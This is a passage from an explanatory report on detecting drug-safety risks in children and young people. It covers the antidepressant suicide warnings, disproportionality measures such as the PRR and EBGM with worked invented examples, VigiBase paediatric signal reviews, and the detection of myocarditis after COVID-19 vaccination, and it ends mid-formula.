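In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning about suicidality in children and adolescents, and companies added it to their labels early in 2005. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs, but the agency advised them to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch for worsening depression or unusual behaviour. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported that the agency extended the warning to young adults in May 2007, citing about five additional cases of suicidality per 1,000 people treated in that group.

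Restricting codeine did little harm to children. But a depressed teenager who goes without treatment is also at risk of suicide, so a warning that frightens families away from treatment could cause the suicidal behaviour it is meant to prevent.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, looked for this effect in the records of 11 American health plans. They projected the trends from before the first advisories in 2003 and compared them with what happened afterwards. By the end of 2006, antidepressant use was below the projection by 31% in adolescents, 24% in people aged 18 to 29, and 14.5% in adults aged 30 to 64, to whom the warnings did not apply.

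Over the same period, hospital visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, which include tranquillisers, rose 22% above the projection in adolescents (95% interval 5% to 39%) and 34% in young adults. Lu and colleagues used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The absolute increase was small, about 77 extra poisonings in a quarter among 2.5 million young people. Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group.

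Spielmans and colleagues object that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point. This is true but a weak objection, because few adolescents take the drugs. The figures imply that about 1.5% of them did in a given quarter, compared with the 2.2% predicted from the earlier trend. A better objection is that much of this gap comes from assuming the earlier rise would have continued, so prescribing to young people levelled off more than it collapsed.

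The measure of suicide attempts, poisoning by psychotropic drugs, is a more serious weakness. Lu and colleagues cited a validation study in which about 80% of these poisonings were suicide attempts, but that figure came from Canadian patients, and the figure for American patients in the same study was 67%. The measure also missed about 60% of attempts. Two of the researchers behind the validation study criticised this use of it and listed five other sources of data that showed no rise in attempts or suicides. Errors of a constant size would not produce a sudden increase, but a change in drug misuse could. In young adults, poisonings by drugs of all kinds did not rise, which is hard to reconcile with a large increase in overdoses taken with suicidal intent.

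### Did the warnings cost lives?

The evidence for claims about deaths is weaker. In 2007 Gibbons and colleagues reported a 14% increase in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, and predicted a further rise in 2005, which did not occur. Spielmans and colleagues add that the FDA ordered the boxed warning only in October 2004, too late to explain a whole year's increase, although the agency's advisories had begun in 2003. Gibbons and colleagues also cited the Netherlands, where youth suicides rose from 34 to 51 in two years, but numbers that small can change considerably by chance.

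A more recent estimate is far larger. In an article on the news site RiverBender, researchers describe a 13-year decline in youth suicides that reversed soon after the 2003 advisories, and estimate almost 6,000 excess deaths from 2005 to 2010. The estimate assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued and that nothing else reversed it. The researchers compare young people with older adults, which helps rule out causes that affect all ages but not causes specific to the young.

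Other changes can easily distort the results of studies like these, which compare trends in whole populations. Spielmans and colleagues describe a Swedish analysis in which suicides fell as antidepressant sales rose. The association disappeared once the researchers accounted for unemployment and alcohol sales. When they separated the data by age, higher sales were associated with more suicides among people under about 25. This doesn't show that antidepressants caused the suicides, because doctors may prescribe more when more young people are in distress.

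The latest systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), supports the critics of the warnings. It identified 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Several found large drops in mental health care, followed by increases in psychotropic poisonings and suicides. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA had intended, and it found no evidence that they did. Stephen Soumerai, a co-author of the 2014 health-plan study, led the review, which uses the same disputed measure of suicide attempts as that study.

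These findings partly support the claim that a warning can harm the group it is meant to protect. The warnings very probably reduced treatment, including among adults they did not address, and there is little sign that they improved monitoring. It is uncertain whether the lost treatment led to more suicide attempts, and the evidence on deaths is weaker still. Researchers cannot randomise a national warning, so they have to judge its effects from the same kind of non-randomised data that left the effects of the drugs uncertain.

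Experts still disagree about what to do. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary also titled *Duty to Warn*, praised Spielmans and colleagues' defence of the warning but noted that most of the data on the warning's consequences are correlational. Goodman had chaired the committee that recommended the warning. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, published a proposal for the FDA to remove it. Dawson and Pies, who reviewed 13 studies this October, conclude that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase deaths by suicide in younger people, though they acknowledge legitimate concerns about children.

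The MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), also published this October, announces a boxed warning in the leaflets that come with the drugs in Britain, and a card for patients. The agency acted after patients and bereaved families questioned whether the old leaflets made the risk clear enough. It also tells patients not to stop treatment without speaking to a clinician. The new warning covers all ages, although in the trials patients over 65 had fewer suicidal events on the drugs than on placebo. If the warning deters older patients from treatment, it could increase their risk.

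## Searching drug-report databases for risks in children

Regulators reanalysed the antidepressant trials because they already suspected the drugs. For most medicines, nobody suspects harm yet, so regulators look for signs of it in spontaneous reports. They receive far too many reports to study one by one. EudraVigilance, the EU's database, received nearly 1.8 million in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Software therefore counts the reports for each pair of drug and adverse event and flags the pairs that people should examine.

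The usual measure is *disproportionality*, which means that an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. It works well only when there are many reports, and few are about children.

### The two-by-two table

Take an invented drug with 6,000 reports, of which 60 mention seizures. The same database holds 900,000 reports about other drugs, and 9,000 of those mention seizures. An analyst arranges the counts like this:

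| | Reports of seizures | Reports of other events only |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 60 | *b* = 5,940 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 9,000 | *d* = 891,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports. Zaccaria, in *Routine signal detection and statistical tools*, a set of slides from the EMA, writes it as

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

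Seizures make up 1% of the reports in both rows, so the PRR is 1 and the drug looks ordinary.

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) is *ad*/*bc*. It is close to the PRR when the event is a small share of reports, and here it is also 1. Its 95% confidence interval runs between the two values of

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)],

the formula in *A real-world investigation of drug-induced hyperglycemia and diabetes mellitus in pediatric populations*. For the invented drug, the interval is 0.77 to 1.29. Nearly all of its width comes from the term 1/*a*, because *a* is by far the smallest count. Adding another million reports about other drugs would hardly narrow it. The precision depends on how many people reported this event with this drug, which is why small age groups cause so much trouble.

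*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that neither ratio measures risk. Both use reports about other drugs in place of the missing denominator, which can mislead analysts. If doctors sent in half as many reports of the invented drug's other side effects, the PRR would rise from 1 to about 2 even if the number of seizures stayed the same. Sequential tests avoid this problem, but they need a denominator because they compare cases, as they accumulate, with a known population.

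Disproportionality gives some protection against stimulated reporting, because a news story that doubles every kind of report about a drug leaves its ratios unchanged. But publicity about one particular event, such as the 1990 coverage of suicidal patients on fluoxetine, raises the ratio for that event.

### Splitting the reports by age

Suppose 500 of the invented drug's 6,000 reports concern adolescents, and 20 of those (4%) mention seizures. Among adolescents taking other drugs, 400 of 40,000 reports (1%) mention seizures, so the PRR for adolescents is 4. For everyone else, seizures appear in 40 of the drug's 5,500 reports and 8,600 of the 860,000 reports for other drugs, which gives a PRR of 0.73. The excess in adolescents and the shortfall at other ages cancel out, so the PRR for the whole database is exactly 1.

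Stratification reveals the problem only if the analyst looks at each age group's ratio. Epidemiologists often calculate a ratio for each group and then combine them into a weighted average, a step called *adjustment*. The standard Mantel–Haenszel weights are larger for groups with more reports. For the invented drug, the age-adjusted PRR is 1.0, which hides the adolescents' risk just as the crude figure did.

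Adjusting for age removes false alarms caused by conditions that are common at certain ages. A drug taken mostly by teenagers will have many reports of acne, whatever the drug does, because teenagers often get acne. Comparing teenagers with teenagers corrects for this. The results for each age group can then reasonably be combined into an average if the drug's effect is the same in all of them, but that average is misleading when the effect differs by age, as it did with antidepressants.

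The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that separate analysis of each subgroup consistently outperformed adjustment. In large international databases, subgroup analysis also found more true reactions than a crude analysis, with a smaller share of false alarms, but small databases may not show the same benefit. Age and region were among the most useful ways to divide the reports.

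*Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023) found much the same in American data. Splitting the reports by age produced 78 signals, compared with 58 from the crude PRR, and improved both sensitivity and precision. Splitting them by sex produced 67. But the c-statistic, which measures how well the ratios rank true reactions above false ones, was only 0.468 for the age analysis, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. So although the extra signals were useful, the size of the ratio was a poor guide to which ones to investigate first.

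The EMA also asks analysts to highlight any pair whose ratio is significantly higher in children than in adults. Its staff tried this on enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that can damage the kidneys. The PRR for kidney reactions was 14.9 in children (95% interval 13.1 to 17.0) and 2.7 in adults (2.5 to 2.8). The staff took this as confirmation that children face a higher risk.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because each ratio is calculated against reports about other drugs in the same age group. Suppose kidney reactions made up 15% of enalapril reports at every age, but only 1% of reports about other drugs in children and 5.6% in adults. The PRRs would be 15 in children and 2.7 in adults. The drug would look more than five times worse in children only because kidney reactions make up a smaller share of other drugs' reports at that age. A gap between the two ratios is a good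 reason to read the children's reports, but it doesn't measure a difference in risk.

### When one drug hides another

Disproportionality analysis relies on most other drugs in the database being unrelated to the event. If a few drugs account for a large share of the event's reports, they raise the expected count for every other drug. This effect, called *masking*, can be severe.

*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, published in October 2026, calculated reporting odds ratios (RORs) for 34 control drugs that should have had no link with osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. The median ROR was 0.16, when it should have been about 1. With the same downward bias, a drug with a true ratio of 4 would show a ratio of about 0.6, and no standard threshold would flag it.

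Drugs for bone loss and HIV drugs involved in lawsuits appeared in 58% of the osteonecrosis cases. When the researchers removed all reports naming those drugs as suspects, the controls' median rose to 0.38. Removing steroid reports as well raised it to 0.44, still less than half of what it should have been. Stimulated reporting of one product can therefore hide harm from another, as well as exaggerate the harm from the first.

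Splitting the data by age can make masking worse, because children of one age tend to take a narrower range of medicines. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compares each of eight drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with the other seven in the same age group. This reduces confounding by indication, since most of the children have the same condition. However, if all eight drugs slowed growth equally, every ratio would be 1 and the comparison would miss the effect. The EMA suggests analysing specific patient groups alongside the whole population, so that an effect shared by the whole class may appear in one comparison even if it is hidden in the other.

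### Damping small counts

Dividing a database by age leaves some drug-event pairs with only one or two reports, and ratios based on so few reports can be enormous. Suppose a drug has one report of an event when the analyst expected 0.01. The observed count is 100 times the expected count, but a single coincidence or coding error could explain the report.

*Shrinkage* pulls such ratios back towards 1 unless there are enough reports to support them. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, set out the calculation. The expected count *E* is the drug's total reports times the event's total reports, divided by all reports. The observed count *N* follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λE*, where *λ* is the true ratio of observed to expected reports. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which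 values of *λ* are plausible before seeing the count. If the prior is a gamma distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, the average estimate of *λ* after seeing the count is

(*N* + *α*) / (*E* + *β*).

With *α* and *β* both set to 0.5, the ratio of 100 shrinks to 1.5/0.51, or 2.94. Adolescents taking the invented drug have 20 seizure reports against an expected 5.2, a ratio of 3.9. The same prior reduces this ratio only to 3.6, because it has much less effect on a ratio based on 20 reports than on one based on a single report.

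Regulators and researchers mostly use two shrinkage measures. The *information component* (IC) is log<sub>2</sub> of the observed count divided by the expected count, with shrinkage applied. An IC of 0 means the event appears as often as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio. The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) estimates its prior from the whole database. It assumes that drug-event pairs fall into two groups, a large one with ratios near 1 and a small one with higher ratios, and fits a gamma distribution to each. The EBGM is then exp(E[ln *λ* | *N*]), the geometric mean of the posterior distribution of *λ* given the count *N*. Tan and colleagues caution that two groups may describe a database poorly when very many pairs have no reports.

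The table lists the usual thresholds, as given in *Age-stratified signals and early onset of adverse events with pregabalin*, and applies them to two invented groups with the same PRR. The larger group is the adolescents described above. The smaller group has a quarter as many reports, with seizures in 5 of 125 reports for the drug and 100 of 10,000 for other drugs. The IC and EBGM figures use the simple prior of 0.5 and 0.5 because an invented drug has no database to estimate a prior from.

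| Measure | Usual threshold | 20 of 500 reports | 5 of 125 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared at least 4 and 3 or more reports | 4.0 (chi-squared 40) | 4.0 (chi-squared 8) |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with 3 or more reports | 4.1 (lower limit 2.6) | 4.1 (lower limit 1.7) |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.85 (lower limit 1.15) | 1.61 (lower limit 0.09) |
| EBGM | 5th percentile above 2 | 3.5 (5th percentile 2.4) | 2.8 (5th percentile 1.3) |

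Seizures are four times as prominent in both groups' reports. The larger group passes all four tests, but the smaller group fails the EBGM test and only just passes the IC test.

The pregabalin study counted a pair as a signal only if it passed all four tests. This reduces false alarms, but the rule can never find more signals than its strictest test would alone, and in a small age group the strictest test is likely to be the EBGM. The EMA instead recommends requiring fewer reports for children than for adults, and warns that requiring a lower confidence limit above 1 could miss reactions whose risk is only moderately raised. The usual EBGM threshold requires a limit above 2. Antidepressants roughly doubled suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paediatric trials, but a drug that doubled an event's share of reports would rarely pass that test, however many reports it had.

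According to the EMA, different formulas can perform about equally well with suitable thresholds, so the threshold matters more than the formula.

### Testing the formulas on known reactions

Osokogu and colleagues (2016) tested how well the PRR and the EBGM find real reactions in children. They used reports from the start of 2004 to September 2012 in FAERS, the FDA's database of spontaneous reports. *Evaluating risk detection methods to uncover ontogenic-mediated adverse drug effect mechanisms* (Giangreco and Tatonetti, 2021) later built on their work.

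The researchers first lost a third of the reports (1,419,524 of 4,285,088) to missing ages, much as de Bie and colleagues had with the same database. After they also removed duplicates and reports about adults and babies exposed in the womb, 115,674 reports about people under 18 remained. Children made up about 4% of the reports that gave a usable age. If they made up the same share of those without one, the researchers lost nearly 59,000 paediatric reports, about half as many as they kept, and such a loss matters most where reports are already scarce.

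The researchers then checked the formulas against a reference list of drug–event pairs. The list contained 37 true pairs, which drug labels and published studies supported, and 90 false pairs, for which the compilers had found no such support.

| | True pairs flagged (sensitivity) | False pairs correctly left alone (specificity) | AUC | AUC after adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 37.9% | 83.8% | 0.731 | 0.688 |
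| EBGM | 17.2% | 91.9% | 0.745 | 0.683 |
| Number of reports alone | – | – | 0.634 | – |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It does not depend on a threshold. The two formulas had almost the same AUC, so the EBGM found fewer true reactions mainly because its threshold was stricter. At the thresholds in routine use, the PRR missed six in ten known reactions and the EBGM missed more than eight in ten.

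Neither formula was significantly better than simply counting reports, although with so few reference pairs the test could have missed a real advantage. The test may also have favored counting, because doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have read about, which raises the counts for established reactions but not for new ones. The test also used all the reports collected by 2012, so the results don't show how early a regulator could have found each reaction.

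Separating the age groups revealed four true pairs that the analysis of all children had missed. The PRR detected ibuprofen with a low platelet count and isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with seizures. The EBGM detected ibuprofen and the antibiotic clarithromycin, each with a severe skin reaction called erythema multiforme. The platelet signal appeared only in adolescents. Separating the groups also showed that a signal the researchers already had, linking ibuprofen to acute liver injury, came from adolescents and not from younger children.

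Adjusting for age did not help. The AUC fell for both formulas, though by amounts that chance could explain. One likely reason is that the adjustment gives more weight to age groups with more reports, which can hide a signal from a smaller group.

But the formulas performed worse on average within separate age groups than for all children together, and their performance fell as the groups got smaller. Results for adolescents, the largest group, were similar to those for all children. In newborns and infants, whose bodies differ most from an adult's, the formulas did no better than chance, and counting reports worked about as well or better.

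### From 55,108 combinations to eight signals

Even a good formula only produces a list that somebody has to read. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* (Star, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden first searched specifically for risks in children. The centre runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global drug-report database, to which more than 130 countries contribute.

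The team took reports about people under 18 received by September 2014 and left out vaccines. It kept drug–event pairs with 3 to 30 reports, from more than one country, including at least one since the start of 2012. The team set the upper limit to favour rare and unfamiliar reactions, but later thought it might have excluded important ones. These criteria left 24,251 pairs. Dividing them among newborns, infants, children aged 2 to 11 and adolescents produced 55,108 combinations of drug, event and age group.

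A disproportionality threshold alone would have left too many drug-event combinations to read. In Osokogu and colleagues' test, the PRR flagged 16% of the pairs that had no real link. At that rate, 24,000 unrelated pairs would produce nearly 4,000 false alarms. The centre instead ranked the combinations with vigiRank, which scores them on disproportionality, how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, and whether they include a written account of the case. The team then filtered the results, for example to select serious events or drugs new to an age group.

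Pharmacists, nurses, doctors and data scientists spent one week reviewing the list. They aimed to find 10 to 15 potential signals, because the centre could investigate roughly that many in depth. They got through 472 combinations, less than 1% of the total.

| | Newborns | Infants to 23 months | Ages 2 to 11 | Ages 12 to 17 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations reviewed | 13 | 37 | 217 | 205 | 472 |
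| Already known | 2 | 11 | 131 | 147 | 291 |
| Better explanation or too little information | 11 | 26 | 68 | 47 | 152 |
| Kept under review | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Potential signals | 0 | 0 | 17 | 10 | 27 |

Much of the week was therefore spent on reactions that doctors already knew about. The 27 potential signals concerned 21 different drug–event pairs, and closer investigation confirmed eight as signals worth publishing.

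The reviewers started with the highest-ranked combinations, so the 54,636 they did not read probably contained a smaller share of potential signals. Even at a tenth of the rate found in those they read, the unread combinations would contain about 300 more potential signals, at least 20 times as many as the centre planned to investigate. Better statistics would have reordered the list without shortening it much.

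The search found risks that a search of all ages had missed. Six of the eight signals concerned possible new side effects, and none was disproportionate in the full database. They included pancreatitis with deferasirox, which removes excess iron from the blood, and kidney damage with the epilepsy drug levetiracetam. Companies later added three of the six to their labels. All six were probably relevant to adults too, so looking at children separately also exposed risks to people outside the subgroup.

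The other two signals concerned how young children came to take a drug. One was the accidental swallowing of olanzapine, an antipsychotic for adults, which was detected through 11 reports of abnormally small pupils when only 0.2 were expected. The other was serious neurological reactions to dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that children under six were still receiving after authorities had advised against it. A search designed only to find events that a drug causes at its normal dose would have missed both.

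Reviewers also used their judgement to select some signals that disproportionality would have rejected. Atomoxetine, an ADHD drug, had 20 reports of dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) in children aged 2 to 11, fewer than the 32 expected. In 13 of the 31 reports the reviewers eventually studied, the child had recovered after stopping the drug. In seven cases, however, the child was also taking an antipsychotic, which was the more likely cause.

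The work was slow after that first week. The centre circulated five signals to member countries in April 2015 and two in June. It circulated the last, weight gain in children taking the allergy drug desloratadine, in April 2017, more than two and a half years after the data cut-off. The Dutch reporting centre had already raised a signal of increased appetite with the same drug in 2011.

None of the eight signals came from children under two, but this is weak evidence that such risks don't exist. The newborn category covers only four weeks of life and the infant category less than two years, so they had fewer reports than the older groups. Of the newborn combinations, 83% had only one or two reports, which kept their vigiRank scores low. Combinations from the two youngest groups were ranked on the same list as those from adolescents, and reviewers saw only 50 of them. Star and colleagues suggest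 reviewing these ages separately, merging them into one group, or using broader event categories so that each has more reports.

Europe's current system also reduces a large number of reports to a small number of signals. In 2025 it generated 14,555 monitoring reports covering 2,799 substances. EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the agency's safety committee assessed 60 signals, 33 of which had come through the agency and 27 through national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommendation to change the product information.

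### Borrowing information from neighbouring ages

Treating each age group as a separate database wastes information. If a drug harms 8-year-olds and 12-year-olds, it probably harms 10-year-olds too, even if few reports concern them. Giangreco and Tatonetti built a model that uses this continuity. They divided 339,741 FAERS reports about people aged up to 21 into seven developmental stages, and modelled the log odds that a report mentions an event as a smooth curve across the stages:

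logit(probability of the event) = *s*(stage, by drug).

The function *s* is a spline, a flexible curve that can bend at each stage. A penalty discourages sharp bends, so each stage's estimate depends partly on the stages next to it. Statisticians call a model built this way a generalised additive model.

To test it, the researchers chose 500 drug–event pairs at random and altered the reports so that the risk of the event with the drug changed with age. The risk rose through childhood in some versions, fell in others, and peaked or dipped in the middle in others. They left another 10,000 pairs unaltered for comparison. The new model detected the artificial patterns more reliably than separate PRRs did. On average, 47% of the PRRs were zero and a further 18% could not be calculated because a stage had no relevant reports, whereas the model always produced a number.

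That number is not always trustworthy. Where a drug had few reports, the model found more of the artificial risks but also raised more false alarms. Its estimate for a stage with no cases depends heavily on data from other ages. The model also assumes that risk changes smoothly with age, which is reasonable when the risk depends on an enzyme that matures over several years, but it might smooth away a danger confined to newborns, such as chloramphenicol poisoning.

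The researchers also tested the model on real reactions, using 26 true pairs and 123 presumed false ones. When any score suggesting a raised risk counted as a detection, the model found 85% of the true pairs and the PRR found 49%, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.62. When the lower confidence limit had to show a raised risk, both methods found only 28%, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.62. The model was therefore better at ranking possible risks but rarely provided firm evidence of them. Its most interesting result was for montelukast, an asthma drug, whose link with paranoia and mood disorders appeared stronger in middle childhood than earlier or later. Separate PRRs did not show this pattern.

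A more recent method, from *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025), shares information between drugs, so that estimates for a new drug with few reports can draw on the pattern for similar drugs. In the researchers' tests, it was much more sensitive than existing methods for rare events and new drugs. They demonstrated it on statins, which few children take, and it does not share information between ages or track how reports change over time. In principle, it could help with a drug that few children have taken, if similar drugs have similar effects in children.

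Paediatric studies published this year still mostly apply the older formulas within age bands. The hyperglycaemia study, for example, covers 504,458 paediatric cases up to early 2025, more than four times as many as Osokogu and colleagues had. It divides them into four age groups and uses the ROR with a minimum of three reports. Its 2,436 cases of high blood sugar or diabetes produced 195 signals. More data has made the search more sensitive but has also given experts more signals to review.

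Another option is to use information that disproportionality ignores, such as timing. *Signal detection in VAERS and EudraVigilance using disproportionality and time to onset* (2018) tested a method that looks for an unusual pattern in the delay between a vaccination and an event. In 1.85 million paediatric reports from VAERS, the American database for vaccines, its AUC was 0.89, against 0.73 for the EBGM. In children under two, the age group in which the drug formulas had failed, it scored 0.88 against 0.67. Vaccines suit this method because parents and doctors usually know the exact date of the dose. The method is less useful when reports omit the timing. In EudraVigilance, 74% of the adolescent vaccine reports omitted it, and the EBGM performed better there, at 0.80 against 0.70.

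## Myocarditis in young men after COVID-19 vaccination, and a test built on it

Regulators compare one drug's reports with another's because they rarely know how many people took either. In the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, however, American authorities counted doses by age, sex and whether the dose was a first or second, and they could estimate background rates from insurance records. About six months into the campaign, they used these figures to identify a risk of *myocarditis* (inflammation of the heart muscle) concentrated in teenage boys and young men. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later used the same case to test a method of finding harmed groups that requires only the reports and each group's share of the population.

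### How doctors and regulators found the risk

The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) together. Clinicians had to report serious events after a COVID-19 vaccine to VAERS, including any that put the patient in hospital, so the system did not rely on spontaneous reports alone. The two agencies put myocarditis on their list of events to watch when vaccination began in December 2020.

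Some of the first cases came from Israel, which vaccinated its population quickly. *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?* cites an early series of six Israeli men with a median age of 23, five of whom fell ill after their second dose. In late April 2021, The Jerusalem Post described a leaked report to the health ministry on 62 cases, 56 of which followed the second dose and 55 of which were in men. In *Israel to investigate mysterious heart inflammation cases following Pfizer jab*, Odenheimer (2021) gave the rates as one in 100,000 among everyone vaccinated and one in 20,000 among men aged 18 to 30.

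A cluster of young male patients was weak evidence by itself. The CDC noted that myocarditis is ordinarily more common in males than in females, and most common in infants, adolescents and young adults. Coincidental cases after vaccination would therefore have occurred disproportionately in young men. The link with the second dose was harder to explain as coincidence, because people have the same background risk in the week after either dose.

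In the United States, a panel of independent vaccine safety experts reviewed the data every week. On 17 May it heard about cases from the Defense Department, VAERS and a network of health plans. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) records that the cases occurred mostly in adolescents and young adults, more often in males and after the second dose, and typically within four days of vaccination. It also says that rates after vaccination "have not differed from expected baseline rates", but the panel still wanted doctors to know about the cases. A week later, according to the CDC, VAERS contained more cases than expected among people aged 16 to 24 after the second dose, while the health plans' records still showed no difference.

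On 23 June the panel called an association in adolescents and young adults "likely", as Rivas (2021) reported in *Data suggests 'likely' link between COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, rare heart issues*. Israel's health ministry announced a similar finding that month, and the link was strongest at ages 16 to 19, according to Fox News. Neither country stopped vaccinating teenagers. The American panel judged that the benefits clearly outweighed the risk, and an Israeli committee approved the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15.

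### Rates by age, sex and dose

Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022) estimated the risk in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*. They covered 354 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, given to 192 million people by the end of August 2021. VAERS had 1,991 reports of myocarditis. CDC doctors checked these against medical records where they could get them, and 1,626 met the agency's definition. The median age was 21, and the median time from dose to symptoms was two days. Almost all the patients under 30 whose records the team reviewed were hospitalized, and 87% of those discharged had no remaining symptoms at discharge.

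For each group, the researchers then divided the number of cases that began within seven days by the number of doses given. They estimated the background rate from insurance claims from 2017 to 2019. The table gives the number of cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine and the ratio of reported to expected cases.

| Age | Males: reported | Males: expected | Ratio | Females: reported | Females: expected | Ratio |
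|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | 70.7 | 0.53 | 133 | 6.4 | 0.17 | 37 |
| 16 to 17 | 105.9 | 1.34 | 79 | 11.0 | 0.42 | 26 |
| 18 to 24 | 52.4 | 1.76 | 30 | 4.1 | 0.38 | 11 |
| 25 to 29 | 17.3 | 1.45 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.48 | 4.6 |
| 30 to 39 | 7.1 | 0.63 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 40 to 49 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.89 | 1.9 |
| 50 to 64 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The risk was highest for boys aged 16 and 17, at about 106 cases per million second doses, compared with 7.3 per million first doses. The average across all ages, both sexes and every dose of either vaccine was under 4 per million, which understated these boys' risk after a second dose by a factor of nearly 30.

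Comparing reported rates with background rates also revealed a risk to girls aged 12 to 15. Myocarditis is so rare in girls of that age that their reported rate was 37 times the expected one, a larger relative increase than in men in their late twenties. The girls had fewer cases per million than the men, so a count of patients would have drawn little attention to them.

Under-reporting cannot explain these excesses, because any missing reports would make the true rates even higher. Stimulated reporting is also unlikely to explain them, because if investigators verify each case, the count cannot be much higher than the number of real cases. Oster and colleagues therefore think the true rates were probably higher than their estimates. The oldest groups in the table support this. Women aged 50 to 64 had about half as many reported cases as coincidence alone would produce. Either doctors did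 not report many of these cases, or some patients whose insurance records were coded as myocarditis did not have it.

Israel's health ministry began actively looking for cases after the early reports and found similar patterns. *Myocarditis after BNT162b2 mRNA Vaccine against Covid-19 in Israel* (2021) describes the results for the Pfizer vaccine. Males aged 16 to 19 had 13.6 times the expected number of cases after the second dose (95% interval 9.3 to 19.2), and about one in 6,600 of them developed the condition. That rate is higher than the VAERS rate for American boys aged 16 and 17. The difference could be due to cases that VAERS missed, but the Israeli study also counted cases for 30 days instead of seven.

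### Why monitoring of all ages found no signal

The American health plans' records should have been the better source, because searching them is a form of active surveillance. The network, called the Vaccine Safety Datalink, checked every week for 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million members of eight health plans, according to *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021).

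*Rapid Cycle Analysis to Monitor the Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a set of slides by Klein for the CDC, explains the comparison. If a vaccinated person develops myocarditis on 3 June, analysts compare everyone who is 1 to 21 days past a dose on that date with people who are 22 to 42 days past one. They match the two groups by age, sex, race and health plan. Both groups chose to be vaccinated, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between people who accept a vaccine and people who refuse it.

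By 21 August the records contained 115 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) among people aged 12 and older in the first three weeks after a dose. The rate was 1.57 times that of the comparison group, with a *p*-value of 0.010. This did not count as a signal, which required a *p*-value below 0.0048. The analysts set the threshold that low because they were testing the data every week for up to two years and wanted to keep the overall chance of a false alarm under 5%. Blood clots in the veins came closer to the threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.006.

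When the team counted only cases in people aged 12 to 39 that doctors had confirmed from medical charts, the ratio rose to 5.63. This is the dilution effect described at the beginning of the report. At the comparison group's rate, the team would have expected about 73 cases across all ages, but only 9 confirmed cases in the younger group. If the younger group accounts for one-eighth of expected cases and has 5.63 times the normal risk, while everyone else's risk is unchanged, the average ratio is 1.58, almost exactly the ratio in the records for all ages. The calculation is rough because the team had not confirmed all the cases in the total.

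The three-week window diluted the risk further, because 44 of the 51 confirmed cases among people aged 12 to 39 occurred in the first week. Counting the first week alone raised the ratio to 15.55, and to 23.84 after the second dose. Among those aged 12 to 17, there were 15 cases in the first week and none in the comparison period, so the team could not calculate a ratio, only its lower confidence limit of 8.19.

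VAERS showed an excess first for several reasons. Vaccination began with older people, and Oster and colleagues suggest that the risk went unnoticed for months because few young people had received the vaccine. The health plans also covered far fewer people. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that they had 6.2 million vaccinated members with a mean age of 49. That is about 3% of the vaccinated people covered by VAERS, so in May the plans would have had only a few young patients. The method also needed time. The FDA did not authorise the Pfizer vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May, and nobody that age could serve as a comparison until 22 days after a dose.

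Such a risk can still be visible in an average over all ages. In Israel the number of cases at all ages was 5.34 times the expected number. The American analysis did not detect the risk because it combined an older population, a long window and unconfirmed diagnoses.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of the population

The CDC could calculate rates because it had background rates for each age and sex. For many products, nobody has background rates. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that does not need them and is intended for algorithms as well as medicines. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a wider case for pooling individual reports about AI systems.

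Let *μ*<sub>0</sub> be a group's share of everyone exposed to the product, and *μ* its share of the reports about one kind of harm. The test asks whether

*μ* > *βμ*<sub>0</sub>,

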